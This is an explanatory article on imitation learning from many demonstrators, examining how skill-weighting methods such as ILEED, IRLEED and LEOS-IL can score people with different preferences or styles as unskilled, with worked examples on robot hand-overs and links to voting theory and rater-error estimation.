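# Mistaking different preferences or styles for low skill when learning from many demonstrators

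## Skill weights and the reasons demonstrators act differently

Imitation learning methods train a computer program to do a task from recordings of people or other programs doing it. They suit tasks that people can show more easily than they can describe, such as driving, flying an aircraft or moving things with a robot arm. The program has to work out its own behaviour from a long list of situations, each paired with what someone did in it, without a written rule for each situation or a running score for success.

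A demonstrator is anyone who supplies the recordings. The recordings are used to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A state is what the machine measures about its situation, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the position of the object in front of it. The simplest way to learn a policy from recordings is behavioural cloning. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes this as logging what a skilled operator does and running a learning algorithm over the log. In current versions, the algorithm looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. It takes the logarithm of the probability that a candidate policy gives to each recorded action and averages these values over all the recorded steps, weighting every step equally regardless of who demonstrated it. It adjusts the policy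 until this average stops rising.

Weighting all recordings equally does little harm when they come from one expert. But large collections come from many people, some of whom are bad at the task. Several methods therefore estimate a skill weight for each demonstrator (many papers call it an expertise score), which sets how much the learned policy follows that person. The method estimates these weights from the recordings alone, usually by measuring how closely each person keeps to a pattern it assumes they all share. A competent person with different aims or habits can therefore get a low weight.

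### Why people depart from the pattern

Skill weights exist to catch differences caused by error. A chess novice, for example, may want to win the endgame but push the wrong pawn. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) uses novices in a large archive of chess games as its example of people whose moves a learner might ignore. Skilled people also make errors. Bain and Sammut found many spurious control movements in flight logs, some from inconsistency and some from pilots correcting for a lapse of attention. These scattered errors did little damage because the learning algorithm pruned away their effects and produced a control rule that flew very smoothly.

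Demonstrators can also act differently because they want different outcomes, even when neither makes a mistake. For example, when two people teach a household robot to clear the table, one might scrape the leftovers into the bin while the other puts them in the fridge.

Demonstrators with a trade-off difference value the same things but rank them differently. For example, two chauffeurs both care about arriving soon and about their passengers' comfort, but one brakes late, while the other slows down much earlier and arrives a minute later.

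A style difference does not even change the ranking. Left-handed and right-handed people can do the same job equally well with mirrored movements. *Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proposed using this difference in a first experiment for a robot that has to recognise how a particular person works.

A demonstrator whose goal, trade-offs or style differ from other people's still did what they set out to do, so giving them a low skill weight is a mistake. Chen (2020), in *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, similarly separated demonstrators who perform at different levels from those who adopt different strategies, and wrote separate algorithms for each problem.

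Differences in style can be hard to separate from differences in skill. A pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by constantly correcting the elevators, the surfaces that tip the nose up and down. Bain and Sammut note that using the throttle is preferred, so an instructor might well mark down a pilot who relies on the elevators.

### Ten people and a robot that hands things over

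Suppose ten people teach a robot to hand objects to someone. Eight move quickly, while the other two move slowly and let go gently. All ten care about both speed and gentleness, but the two groups rank them differently. Everyone does exactly what they intend every time, so the difference between the groups comes from their priorities, not from mistakes.

Suppose each person records the same number of hand-overs, and each hand-over is either fast or slow. Behavioural cloning then produces a policy that hands over fast eight times in ten and slowly twice in ten. This policy matches the group's behaviour and reflects all ten demonstrators, but it is an odd way to treat the person in front of the robot, who gets a fast or slow hand-over at random.

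Skill-weighting methods start from a premise that behavioural cloning can do without as a description of the data: all demonstrators aim at one best policy and differ only in how well they carry it out. Call this the shared-optimum assumption. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, state it unusually plainly. They define a demonstrator's expertise, written α, as the probability that any given pair of state and action in that person's recordings came from the optimal policy. The person's data then have the form

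α × (behaviour of the optimal policy) + (1 − α) × (behaviour of a suboptimal policy)

and the two behaviours in brackets are the same for everybody. Only α varies from person to person.

The formula can treat the ten people's behaviour only as good or bad. If fast hand-overs count as good, slow ones must count as bad, because the formula can't represent behaviour that is good by another ranking. The α of a slow demonstrator therefore falls towards zero. Consistency doesn't prevent this. An onlooker who saw the same gentle movement fifty times would conclude that the person meant it, but in the model each repetition is more evidence of low skill.

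The formula does not determine which behaviour is good. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can therefore give the best demonstrators the lowest scores. To correct this, they show an expert five state-action pairs and flip all the labels if most of those five are wrong. In their tests, a single query worked about as well. This check is sensible for a simulated walking robot, where one version of the program walks much better than the other. For the hand-overs, however, the expert's verdict on a slow, gentle movement will depend on how that expert ranks speed and gentleness, so the check can still mistake a different preference for low skill.

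### From anaesthetists to pilots

Scoring people against one another without an answer key is much older than robot learning. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers err without knowing patients' true condition. Walter and Irwig (1988), in their review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, recount that the study used five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure starts with a guess at each patient's true condition and uses it to compute an error rate for each observer. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

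The method assumes that each patient has one true state. It also assumes that the observers' errors are independent given that state, so if several observers share a habit, their agreement looks like accuracy.

Walter and Irwig recognized this danger. In their main example, three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The second reader was the only one to see thickening in 59 men, compared with 23 for the first reader and 21 for the third. The fitted model estimated a false-positive rate of 3.5% for the second reader and about 1% for each of the others. It also estimated that the second reader missed cases at a higher rate, but that difference was within the wide margins of error.

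Walter and Irwig wrote that the reader who disagreed with the other two might be less accurate or might be following a different diagnostic strategy, so they did not conclude that he was the worst of the three. The figures are also consistent with the other two readers making the same errors. With three readers, the model estimates seven quantities from seven independent counts, which leaves no spare counts for testing whether the model fits. Adding readers would allow such a test, but would not by itself show why one of them disagrees.

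Beliaev and colleagues later extended the approach from labels to actions, citing Dawid and Skene as a source. Walter and Irwig's readers each had one rate for false alarms and another for missed cases, so a reader who called thickening sooner than his colleagues would be recognisable by having more false alarms and fewer misses. The α of Pan and colleagues is a single number, which makes some of the original caution harder to exercise, because a low value looks the same whatever produced it.

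The larger change is in what people disagree about. A pleura is either thickened or not, even if no one can be certain which, but it is much less clear that there is a correct speed for handing over a cup. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make the same distinction for annotators, who label or compare items rather than demonstrate actions. At one end of their scale are tasks like counting the words in a document, where disagreement is noise and should be removed. At the other are tasks like identifying sexist or political language, where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and disagreement carries information worth keeping. They add that people also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks, so not all disagreement should be kept.

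They also describe a UCLA team that built a scheme for classifying violence on television and worked hard to get its annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Closeness to a common pattern is evidence of skill only if the pattern itself is good.

Early work on imitation learning already had to deal with differences between competent people. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) had a program learn to fly a simulated aircraft from the logs of human pilots. Three people each flew the same strict flight plan thirty times, from take-off through two turns to landing, which produced about 90,000 logged control events. The researchers then built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data. According to Bain and Sammut, they kept the data separate because pilots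 can fly the same plan in different ways, for example in how they use the throttle and elevators.

This experiment is better evidence that the people running it thought pooling the pilots' data was unwise than that pooling measurably hurt performance. Researchers have since come to treat it as a finding that one pilot is better than three. Paleja and Gombolay report that averaging the pilots' trajectories led to worse performance than using a single one. Their earlier paper, *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019), makes a weaker claim, that the variation made it more practical to learn from a single trajectory and disregard the rest. Bain and Sammut's own account is more modest still, and presents separating the pilots as a way to simplify the learning task.

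The researchers still had good reason to worry about variation between pilots, though much of it was a matter of style. When the aircraft sinks a little, one pilot adds thrust and another raises the nose. A program trained on both logs together gets two responses to the same instrument readings. The pruning that usefully removed slips from one pilot's log could then remove the whole technique of a pilot who flies differently from most, since both are rare responses in the pooled data. This can happen even when all the pilots are good, and their goals were the same because the flight plan prescribed the altitudes, distances and headings.

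### Where the views part

One dispute is over whether behaviour can reveal the cause of a deviation. A recording of someone reaching slowly for a cup may show care, uncertainty or a sore shoulder. Optimists can argue that enough recordings of each person should separate slips from intentions, because slips tend to vary while intentions repeat. But a novice with a wrong idea also repeats it consistently. For labelling work, Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies in which researchers check whether disagreements come from mistakes, unclear instructions or personal judgment. This requires information about the task and the people as well as the labels, and someone who downloads an archive of robot recordings may be unable to question the demonstrators.

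A common kind of experiment cannot show how often this mistake happens. Pan and colleagues made six artificial demonstrators for each test by mixing steps from a fully trained program with steps from an early version of the same program. In such data, every departure from the best policy is worse by design. Good results therefore show that skill weights work when the shared-optimum assumption holds, but not how often real demonstrators differ in preference or style rather than skill. Chen considered the problem common, arguing that almost all work in the field assumes demonstrations are near-optimal and people accomplish the task in the same way, and that everyday users violate this assumption.

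Even if the robot's designers knew for certain that the two slow demonstrators meant every movement, they would still have to decide whose preferences should count in a single policy for handing over the cup. Sometimes the robot can adapt to each person. Paleja and Gombolay imagine a robot scrub nurse that passes instruments during an operation and learns what each surgeon prefers. Because it works with one known surgeon at a time, it doesn't have to decide which surgeon is right. A robot that serves strangers in a hospital corridor can't adapt this way. It can follow the majority, alternate between the two styles or settle on a speed in between, but each option favors some people's way of acting over others'. Kraus and Kroll would start from the people who have to agree with the result and collect judgments that represent them. For the hand-overs, those are the people receiving the cup,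 and their preferences may not split eight to two as the demonstrators did.

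## The case for weighting demonstrators by estimated skill

People may disagree about how fast a robot should hand them a cup, but nobody wants the robot to drop it. Researchers who need thousands of recordings can rarely get them all from experts, so they recruit more widely. Beliaev and colleagues mention RoboTurk, a project that collected robot demonstrations from 54 people. Some demonstrators drop cups, and behavioural cloning copies their failures along with their successes. If the cup is dropped in one of every five recorded hand-overs, a policy that reproduces the recordings faithfully will drop it just as often.

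Errors also build up over a task. Suppose 5% of recorded steps are slips, and a slip at any step of a twenty-step task can ruin it. A policy that copies the demonstrators faithfully will complete all twenty steps without a slip only 36% of the time. Bain and Sammut could rely on pruning to remove their pilots' slips because the slips were scattered departures from a good habit. When most demonstrators are bad at the task, good habits are rare, and pruning may remove them instead.

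### What equal votes waste

Voting theorists worked out how to pool the judgments of people with unequal ability long before robot researchers took up the problem. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, studied a group that has to choose between two options. Suppose one option is correct, and each is equally likely to be the correct one before anybody votes. Each member picks the correct option with a known probability p, independently of the others. The group is then right most often if it gives each member the weight

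log(p / (1 − p))

and follows the side with the larger total. These are called log-odds weights, because p / (1 − p) is the odds that the member is right.

Suppose some members vote for A and the rest for B, and each member has their own probability p of being right. If A is correct, the probability of this split is the product of p for everyone who chose A and 1 − p for everyone who chose B. If B is correct, the two factors swap. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves a factor of p / (1 − p) for each supporter of A and the inverse for each supporter of B. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so if each member's vote has weight log(p / (1 − p)), A is more likely to be correct exactly when its supporters' weights add up to more than B's.

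Shapley and Grofman give an example with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. If one of the two strong members decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. If all five vote with equal weight, the figure falls to 87.7%. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the member is right raises it to 92.7%. A strong member's vote then counts about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's, so the strong members decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the weak members decides it when the strong members disagree.

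This is the strongest case for skill weights, because less skilled members have less influence but still contribute. Someone who is right 60% of the time still improves the group's decision. A person gets a weight of zero only if they are right exactly half the time. Below 50% the weight is negative, and the group does best to count that person's vote for the other side.

The gain from weighting is not always large. Shapley and Grofman note that simple majority rule may come close to the optimum, especially in large groups. Weights matter most when there are only a few demonstrators and they differ widely in ability.

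### Estimating skill without an answer key

The voting formula needs each person's p, which the people training a robot usually don't know. ILEED, a method from Beliaev and colleagues, estimates p together with the policy, using only the recordings and a label showing who made each one.

The first step is to express skill as a number between 0 and 1:

ρ = σ(⟨f(s), ω_i⟩)

The short list of numbers f(s) represents how much each of several skills matters in state s, and ω_i represents how good demonstrator i is at each skill. The angle brackets denote multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. One person can therefore get a high ρ at the sink and a low one when vacuuming. Nobody has to name the skills, because the computer fits both lists to the recordings.

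The second step says what a person with a given ρ will do. If π* is the best policy and |A| is the number of available actions, the probability that the demonstrator takes action a is

ρ × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

In this model, the demonstrator follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements rather than a list of actions, so the model instead widens the best policy's spread of movements as ρ falls.

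In the third step, the computer searches for the policy, the state lists and the demonstrator lists that together make all the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every ρ were fixed at 1, this would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

Training weights each recorded action by the probability that it came from the best policy and not from a random pick. Suppose a state has four possible actions, and the current estimate of the best policy gives one of them a probability of 0.9. If someone with ρ = 0.9 takes that action, the weight is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.025), or 97%. For someone with ρ = 0.1, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.225), or 29%, so the first person's action counts more than three times as much. For an action that the current policy gives only 3%, the weights are 52% and 1%. Unusual actions from a poor demonstrator therefore have almost no effect, and neither do those from a competent person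 wrongly scored as poor.

When there are two possible actions in a state and the best policy always takes the same one, the model reduces to the voting formula. A demonstrator with expertise ρ takes the right action with probability (1 + ρ) / 2, so Shapley and Grofman's strong and weak voters correspond to ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2. With those skill levels fixed, the policy that best fits one recorded choice from each person takes the same action that a log-odds vote would select.

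Beliaev and colleagues also give an example, with three states and three actions, in which the learned policy is better than both demonstrators. The best policy takes the first action 80% of the time in the first state and the third action 80% of the time in the third state. One demonstrator matches it in the first state but takes the right action only 40% of the time in the third, and the other does the reverse. They behave alike in the middle state. Behavioural cloning averages the two demonstrators and takes the right action 60% of the time in each outer state. ILEED recovers the 80% in both, because the demonstrations are more probable if each demonstrator is weak in one state than if both follow the same average policy.

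The model picks 80% over 40% because it defines incompetence as random picking, which can only make a person's choices more even across the actions. Adding random picks to an 80–10–10 split can produce 40–30–30, but adding them to 40–30–30 can't produce 80–10–10. The model therefore rates the more decisive person as more skilled, which is sensible when both lean towards the same action.

### What the recovery lemma assumes

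Beliaev and colleagues prove a lemma that the best policy is this procedure's only solution if the demonstrators behave as the formula says, the computer can represent the best policy, and every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state. The lemma also assumes that the state lists f(s) are known, although in practice the computer has to learn them too. They name this as a limitation, particularly when the recordings leave parts of the task unexplored.

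The lemma also requires that different states call for overlapping skills, because data from a single state can be ambiguous. Suppose perfect demonstrators choose among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Demonstrators with ρ = 0.7 who are trying to always take the first action would produce the same probabilities, since 0.7 + 0.3 / 3 = 0.8. No amount of data from that state alone can distinguish these two explanations. When the required skills overlap, lowering everyone's ρ in one state would worsen the fit in another.

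This ambiguity does little harm to the ranking of people, because it multiplies everyone's ρ in a given state by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The assumption about how demonstrators behave matters much more, because it includes the assumption that they all share the same optimum. The lemma shows that ILEED finds the best policy if everyone aims at it with some random error, but it can't be used to check whether they do.

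### Simulations, a robot arm and chess

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. In one test, the task was to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the top score was about 1. One of the ten demonstrators followed a trained program 99% of the time, while the other nine did so 1% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Behavioural cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91.

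The theory predicts this, but another result from the same test complicates the explanation. When all ten demonstrators followed the trained program 99% of the time, cloning scored 0.63 and ILEED scored 0.94. The demonstrators were equally skilled in that case, so part of ILEED's lead must come from something else, such as how it handles the 1% of steps that were random.

The test with human demonstrators used Robomimic, a set of robot recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). In its multi-operator part, six people steered a robot arm by remote control and made 50 recordings each. Two are classed as "better" operators, two as "okay" and two as "worse". In the task, Square, the robot had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod within a time limit. The comparison method was BC-RNN,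 a version of behavioural cloning with a memory of earlier steps. The table shows each learned policy's success rate in per cent.

| Operators whose recordings the method used | BC-RNN | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | +7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | +8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | +6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | +4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | +4.0 |
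| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | +3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | +4.8 |

ILEED did better on average, but its lead was largest when both operators had the same grade and disappeared when all three grades were present. That is odd for a method that works by telling good operators from bad ones. Operators with the same grade can still differ in skill, and the larger sets had more recordings, which may have left less room for improvement. The table doesn't show how much each of these explains the pattern. Beliaev and colleagues averaged ILEED over three training runs and copied the BC-RNN figures from the earlier study, so differences of three or four points deserve some caution.

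The weaker operators' recordings were also useful. With equal weights, the two better operators' recordings alone gave a success rate of 66.0%, and adding everyone else's raised it to 78.0%. Discarding the "worse" and "okay" recordings to deal with low skill would therefore have lowered the success rate. Similarly, the weaker members in the voting example still improved the decision.

Even the operators with the lowest grade got the nut onto the rod in every demonstration. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a later paper that uses the collection, describes each task's data as 300 successful demonstrations that include both suboptimal paths and several ways of doing the task. The grades don't show how much of the difference between operators was clumsiness and how much was style.

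Chess gave a clearer test of whether the scores track skill. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million online games and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED was not given the ratings or the rules of chess. Its average expertise estimates, from the weakest group to the strongest, were .9207, .9274, .9298, .9328 and .9329. A random ordering of the five groups would match the order by rating with a probability of 1 in 120.

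The estimates are close together, and the top two groups are practically tied. Beliaev and colleagues reply that a few percentage points of accuracy can separate players with very different ratings. More importantly, the test scored groups of many players. Averaging would hide one player's fondness for an unusual but sound plan, so the result doesn't show that the method can rank individuals. The policy that ILEED learned was still poor at chess. According to a strong chess program, it lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

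The robot task and chess both have an agreed measure of success. Whether the nut is on the rod doesn't depend on the observer, and chess players accept the same rules about who has won. A higher score therefore means the policy got better at something all the demonstrators were trying to do.

The most impressive result came from a simulation in which a program had to get through three grid worlds in a row, and each of three demonstrators had mastered a different one. When the demonstrators were almost random outside their own specialty, the best of them scored 0.44, cloning scored 0.10, and ILEED scored 0.70. A version of ILEED that used one skill estimate per person for all states scored 0.19. Beliaev and colleagues let a person's skill vary from state to state only in this experiment, because doing so had not improved the results in the others.

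### Allowing for mistaken aims

ILEED can model a bad demonstrator only as someone who acts at random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) also allows for demonstrators who pursue the wrong aim. Its method, IRLEED, uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone seems to be pursuing and then trains a policy to pursue it. IRLEED models each person as pursuing a shared "true" reward plus a personal deviation. A rationality coefficient measures how reliably the person's choices follow that sum, with zero meaning random choice.

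This allows for a demonstrator who consistently pursues a different goal, but the model treats the difference as an error. Beliaev and Pedarsani call the deviation a lack of accuracy, and the final policy optimizes only the shared reward. If all the deviations are zero and the method ignores how actions affect later states, IRLEED becomes ILEED.

The recordings alone aren't enough to determine how much of each person's reward is shared and how much is personal deviation. A model with no shared reward and a separate reward for each person could fit them just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalising large deviations, but they say they can't guarantee recovering the true reward.

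In a simulated grid world, IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than a standard method that treats all demonstrators alike. The simulation drew each demonstrator's deviation at random around zero, so the deviations tended to cancel out. A preference that many demonstrators share would not cancel out. On two Atari games with both computer and human recordings, IRLEED beat a comparable method without skill estimates by 17% and ILEED by 41%. The human recordings also had different colours and a different sampling rate, so the comparison partly tested how well the methods cope with mismatched data.

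### Learning from mostly bad data

Pan and colleagues also object to ILEED's treatment of low skill as random picks, because a person who struggles with part of a job may do it wrong in the same way every time. Their method, LEOS-IL, replaces the random picks with an unknown suboptimal policy. As in the formula given earlier, everyone's recordings mix the same good and bad policies, and α is the share that comes from the good policy.

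The method separates the two by learning to guess who made each recorded step. Suppose two people recorded equally many steps, one with α = 0.9 and the other with α = 0.1. A step that only the good policy produces has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, and a step that only the bad policy produces has a 10% chance. The guesses therefore sort the steps into two groups. Since α is unknown, the method starts with random values and uses them to convert the guesses into an estimated probability that each step is optimal. It then sets each person's α to the share of their steps with a probability above 0.5 and repeats the process.

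Sometimes all the α values come out nearly equal. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure and restart from new random values until the estimates spread out. That is reasonable if skill varies, as their method assumes. But if six people were equally skilled, the procedure would discard the correct answer and keep restarting until some other difference between them produced a spread.

In a second stage, a program practises the task in a simulator and gets a reward for actions that the scoring model rates as probably optimal. The scoring model keeps training on the program's attempts, which removes many early mistakes.

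The tests with the six artificial demonstrators used four simulated bodies that learn to move. Each demonstrator contributed 5,000 steps, and α ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the average rewards, along with those of the early and fully trained programs that supplied the steps.

| Body | Early program | Fully trained program | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 |
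| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 21 | 17 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 |

LEOS-IL estimated the α values with average errors below 0.004. In a harder test, the demonstrators' α values lay between 0.05 and 0.15, so about nine in ten of their steps came from the bad program. The estimates were too high but still ranked the demonstrators correctly. The simulated ant earned a reward of 5,932, which was 88% of the fully trained program's reward. A learner can evidently learn a lot from mostly bad data when the shared-optimum assumption is true.

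The comparison with ILEED is uneven because LEOS-IL could practise in the simulator, while ILEED and cloning had only the recordings. Other methods that could practise did better than those two on most of the bodies, though LEOS-IL still earned at least twice as much reward as these other methods. The figures also depend on when training stops. On the swimmer, ILEED's best version during training earned 345 and cloning's earned 329, both higher than the 305 for LEOS-IL. The low figures in the table are averages over the last five versions. These averages are fair, since picking the best version requires knowing the true reward, but they understate how much the older methods had learned.

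Comparing ILEED with plain cloning is more informative because both used the same recordings. ILEED did better on two bodies and worse on two. When the bad steps followed a pattern instead of being random, its skill weights brought no clear benefit. Estimating skill evidently requires a roughly correct idea of what low skill looks like, even when all the demonstrators share one goal.

### Which pile is the good one?

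LEOS-IL can label the good recordings as bad and the bad ones as good, which is why Pan and colleagues need an expert to check a few labels. If the good and bad policies change places and every α becomes 1 − α, the formula predicts exactly the same recordings. More data can't fix this, because both versions fit any amount of data equally well. Pan and colleagues say that without labels their method does something similar to clustering, and that someone has to identify which cluster is which.

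With a single question to the expert, the ant earned 5,434 in the main test and 5,810 in the harder one, compared with 6,085 and 5,932 with five questions. Pan and colleagues explain that the sorting was more than 99% accurate in the main test, so asking about almost any step would give the right answer. In the harder test, the sorting was only 90% accurate in one set of runs. At that accuracy, asking about one randomly chosen step would give the wrong answer one time in ten, while the majority of five would be wrong less than one time in a hundred, so the four extra questions are worth asking.

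The recordings show only how people differ, and the expert's few answers determine which end of the scale counts as skilled for everyone in the data.

### When skill weights are the right tool

Weighting demonstrators by skill first requires that they share a purpose. Nitzan and Paroush limit their analysis to people with "identical objectives" who differ in their ability to see how to reach them. *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* defines the correct choice as the option that best suits the experts' shared purpose. Shapley and Grofman offer log-odds weights as a way to make a group accurate, which they treat as a separate question from the older one of how to combine people's preferences.

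They also suggest that when there may be no correct answer, "correct" can be defined as whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. The mathematics still works, but p then measures how often a person sides with the majority. Someone with a firm minority taste would get a p below one half and a negative weight. Weighting people this way is good for predicting majority opinion, but the weight does not measure a person's ability.

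People's errors must also be reasonably independent. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If all three agree, the group must be wrong. A shared habit is a more common problem, as with Dawid and Skene's observers. If four of six robot operators learned a clumsy grip from the same video, the two who grasp the nut properly get the low scores.

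Skill weights therefore work best when a few people of very unequal ability do a job with an agreed result and make different mistakes. The agreed result also lets researchers check the weights. If a method wrongly gives a low score to a competent operator who approaches the rod from the left, the robot loses some useful examples, and its success rate may fall. If the rate doesn't fall, the wrong score does no harm to people who only want the nut on the rod.

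That check stops working when people care about how a task is done as well as the result. A fast hand-over and a slow, gentle one both count as a delivered cup, so the success rate would stay the same even if the weighting had removed every gentle hand-over from the policy.

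## How a consistent minority can be scored as unskilled

Whether skill weights remove the gentle hand-overs depends on how many actions are available, how often the two groups differ and how much each person records. The calculations below illustrate this by applying the formula that Beliaev and colleagues use in ILEED to the ten people from the earlier example. Beliaev and colleagues did not publish these calculations.

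### Ten people and four actions

Suppose the robot can take one of four actions at each step: move fast, move slowly, put the object on a table or wait. Of ten people, eight always move fast and two always move slowly, and each person records n steps. ILEED looks for the policy and the expertise value ρ for each person that together make these recordings most probable. A ρ of 1 means following the best policy, and a ρ of 0 means acting at random.

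In one candidate, the best policy moves fast 80% of the time and slowly 20% of the time, and everyone has ρ = 1. If each person records a single step, the probability that the eight move fast and the two move slowly is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067. In the other candidate, the best policy always moves fast, the eight have ρ = 1 and the two have ρ = 0. The eight fast moves then have probability 1, and each slow move has probability 1/4, because a person with ρ = 0 picks at random among four actions. The product is 0.0625, about nine times as high.

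With n steps per person, the log-likelihoods (the logarithms of these probabilities, where closer to zero is better) are

- keeping both ways: n × (8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2) = −5.00n
- scoring the two as random: n × (2 ln 0.25) = −2.77n

No other combination of policy and scores does better than −2.77n, so the best fit assigns the two slow demonstrators an expertise of zero and learns a policy that never moves slowly. Behavioural cloning would have moved slowly 20% of the time. More data makes the problem worse, because each further step per person multiplies the advantage of the wrong explanation by nine.

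This happens because even a policy that kept both ways would give a slow move a probability of only 20%, while random picking gives it 25%. Lowering the two people's ρ therefore improves the fit from the start, and each improvement leads to further ones. The table's results come from starting with cloning's policy and everyone at ρ = 0.5, then repeatedly recomputing how likely each recorded action is to have come from the best policy and using these probabilities as weights to update the policy and the scores.

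| Round | Policy moves slowly | ρ of the two | ρ of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 12.7% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each time the two people's score falls, slow moves get less weight, so they become rarer in the policy and the score falls again. ILEED's own software changes the numbers in many small steps instead of these large ones, but it moves towards the same best fit.

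### When random picking stops being a good excuse

Random picking explains the two slow demonstrators well only because there are so few actions to pick from. With 100 actions, someone choosing at random would almost never move slowly every time. Scoring the two as random gives a loss of 2 ln |A| per step, where |A| is the number of actions, while the 80–20 policy, which keeps both ways, still has a loss of 5.00. With 13 or more actions, the 80–20 policy therefore fits better and everyone keeps full weight.

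A smaller minority needs more actions to protect it, because explaining away fewer people costs less.

| Size of the minority | Actions needed before it keeps full weight |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26 |
| 2 in 10 | 13 |
| 3 in 10 | 8 |
| 4 in 10 | 6 |

This protection does not depend on whether the minority's way is good. Two people who always did something useless would also keep full weight with 13 actions, and the policy would copy them 20% of the time. If the robot's list of actions grows to include ones that nobody takes, a person's score can rise from 0 to 1 even though everyone behaves as before.

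Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED fits the data strictly better than cloning unless all the demonstrators behave identically, but their proof assumes that each demonstrator's behaviour is a noisier or less noisy copy of one policy. The two groups here don't meet that assumption, so the proof is consistent with the result for 13 actions, where both methods arrive at the same 80–20 policy and fit the data equally well even though the groups never behave alike.

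With six to twelve actions, where the ends of the scale compete, the result also depends on the starting values. Slow moves are then more probable under the 80–20 policy than under random picking, so a training run that gets near that policy can settle there, even though scoring the two as random would fit better overall. With eight actions, for example, the calculation in the first table would keep both ways, but a run with different starting values could lose the slow one.

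Beliaev and colleagues handle uneven runs by restarting training several times and keeping the run with the highest likelihood. This worked well in their simulations. On the grid world with obstacles, the chance that the learned policy beat the average demonstrator rose from 37% with one run to 84% with the best of twenty. But their demonstrators erred at random, so a better fit meant a better policy. With the hand-overs, the same method would find and keep the run that had dropped the two slow demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues did not use restarts in their test on the robot arm.

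### People who differ only some of the time

Few people disagree with their colleagues about everything. The two careful demonstrators might slow down only when the object is fragile or the person receiving it is seated, and otherwise move like everyone else. Suppose there are again four actions and the groups differ in a share d of the states. Suppose also that each person has one expertise value for the whole task, as in most of ILEED's tests.

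A low score now has a price. It makes the two people's slow moves easier to explain, but it makes their agreement with the others in the remaining states look like luck. If the policy follows the majority everywhere, the best-fitting score for the two is

ρ = 1 − 4d/3

and it reaches zero when they differ in three quarters of the states. The alternative is to leave them at ρ = 1 and let the policy mix both ways in the disputed states. That fits better until d reaches about 49%.

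The next table compares this score with that of someone who wants exactly what the majority wants but makes random errors across all states and all three other actions.

| Share of steps that depart from the majority | Score if the departures are chosen | Score if they are random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

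ILEED can distinguish a consistent difference in style from random errors when the difference affects up to nearly half the states, because a policy can accommodate a difference that always occurs in the same states but not errors that might occur anywhere. Past that point the skill score drops abruptly, and a careful person who slows down for 60% of the objects gets the same 0.2 as someone who makes errors in 60% of the steps.

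The two demonstrators also have the same average log-likelihood per step under the fitted model, 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.2. A researcher who checked how well the model explained each of them would therefore see no difference and have no reason to look at either again.

The number measures distance from a policy, and in ILEED's own tests, greater distance did not always mean worse performance. In a grid world where the program had to find a key and open a door, the trained program that defined full expertise scored 0.87, while a version that acted at random 10% of the time scored 0.90. Beliaev and colleagues explain that the trained program sometimes got stuck, and a random move freed it.

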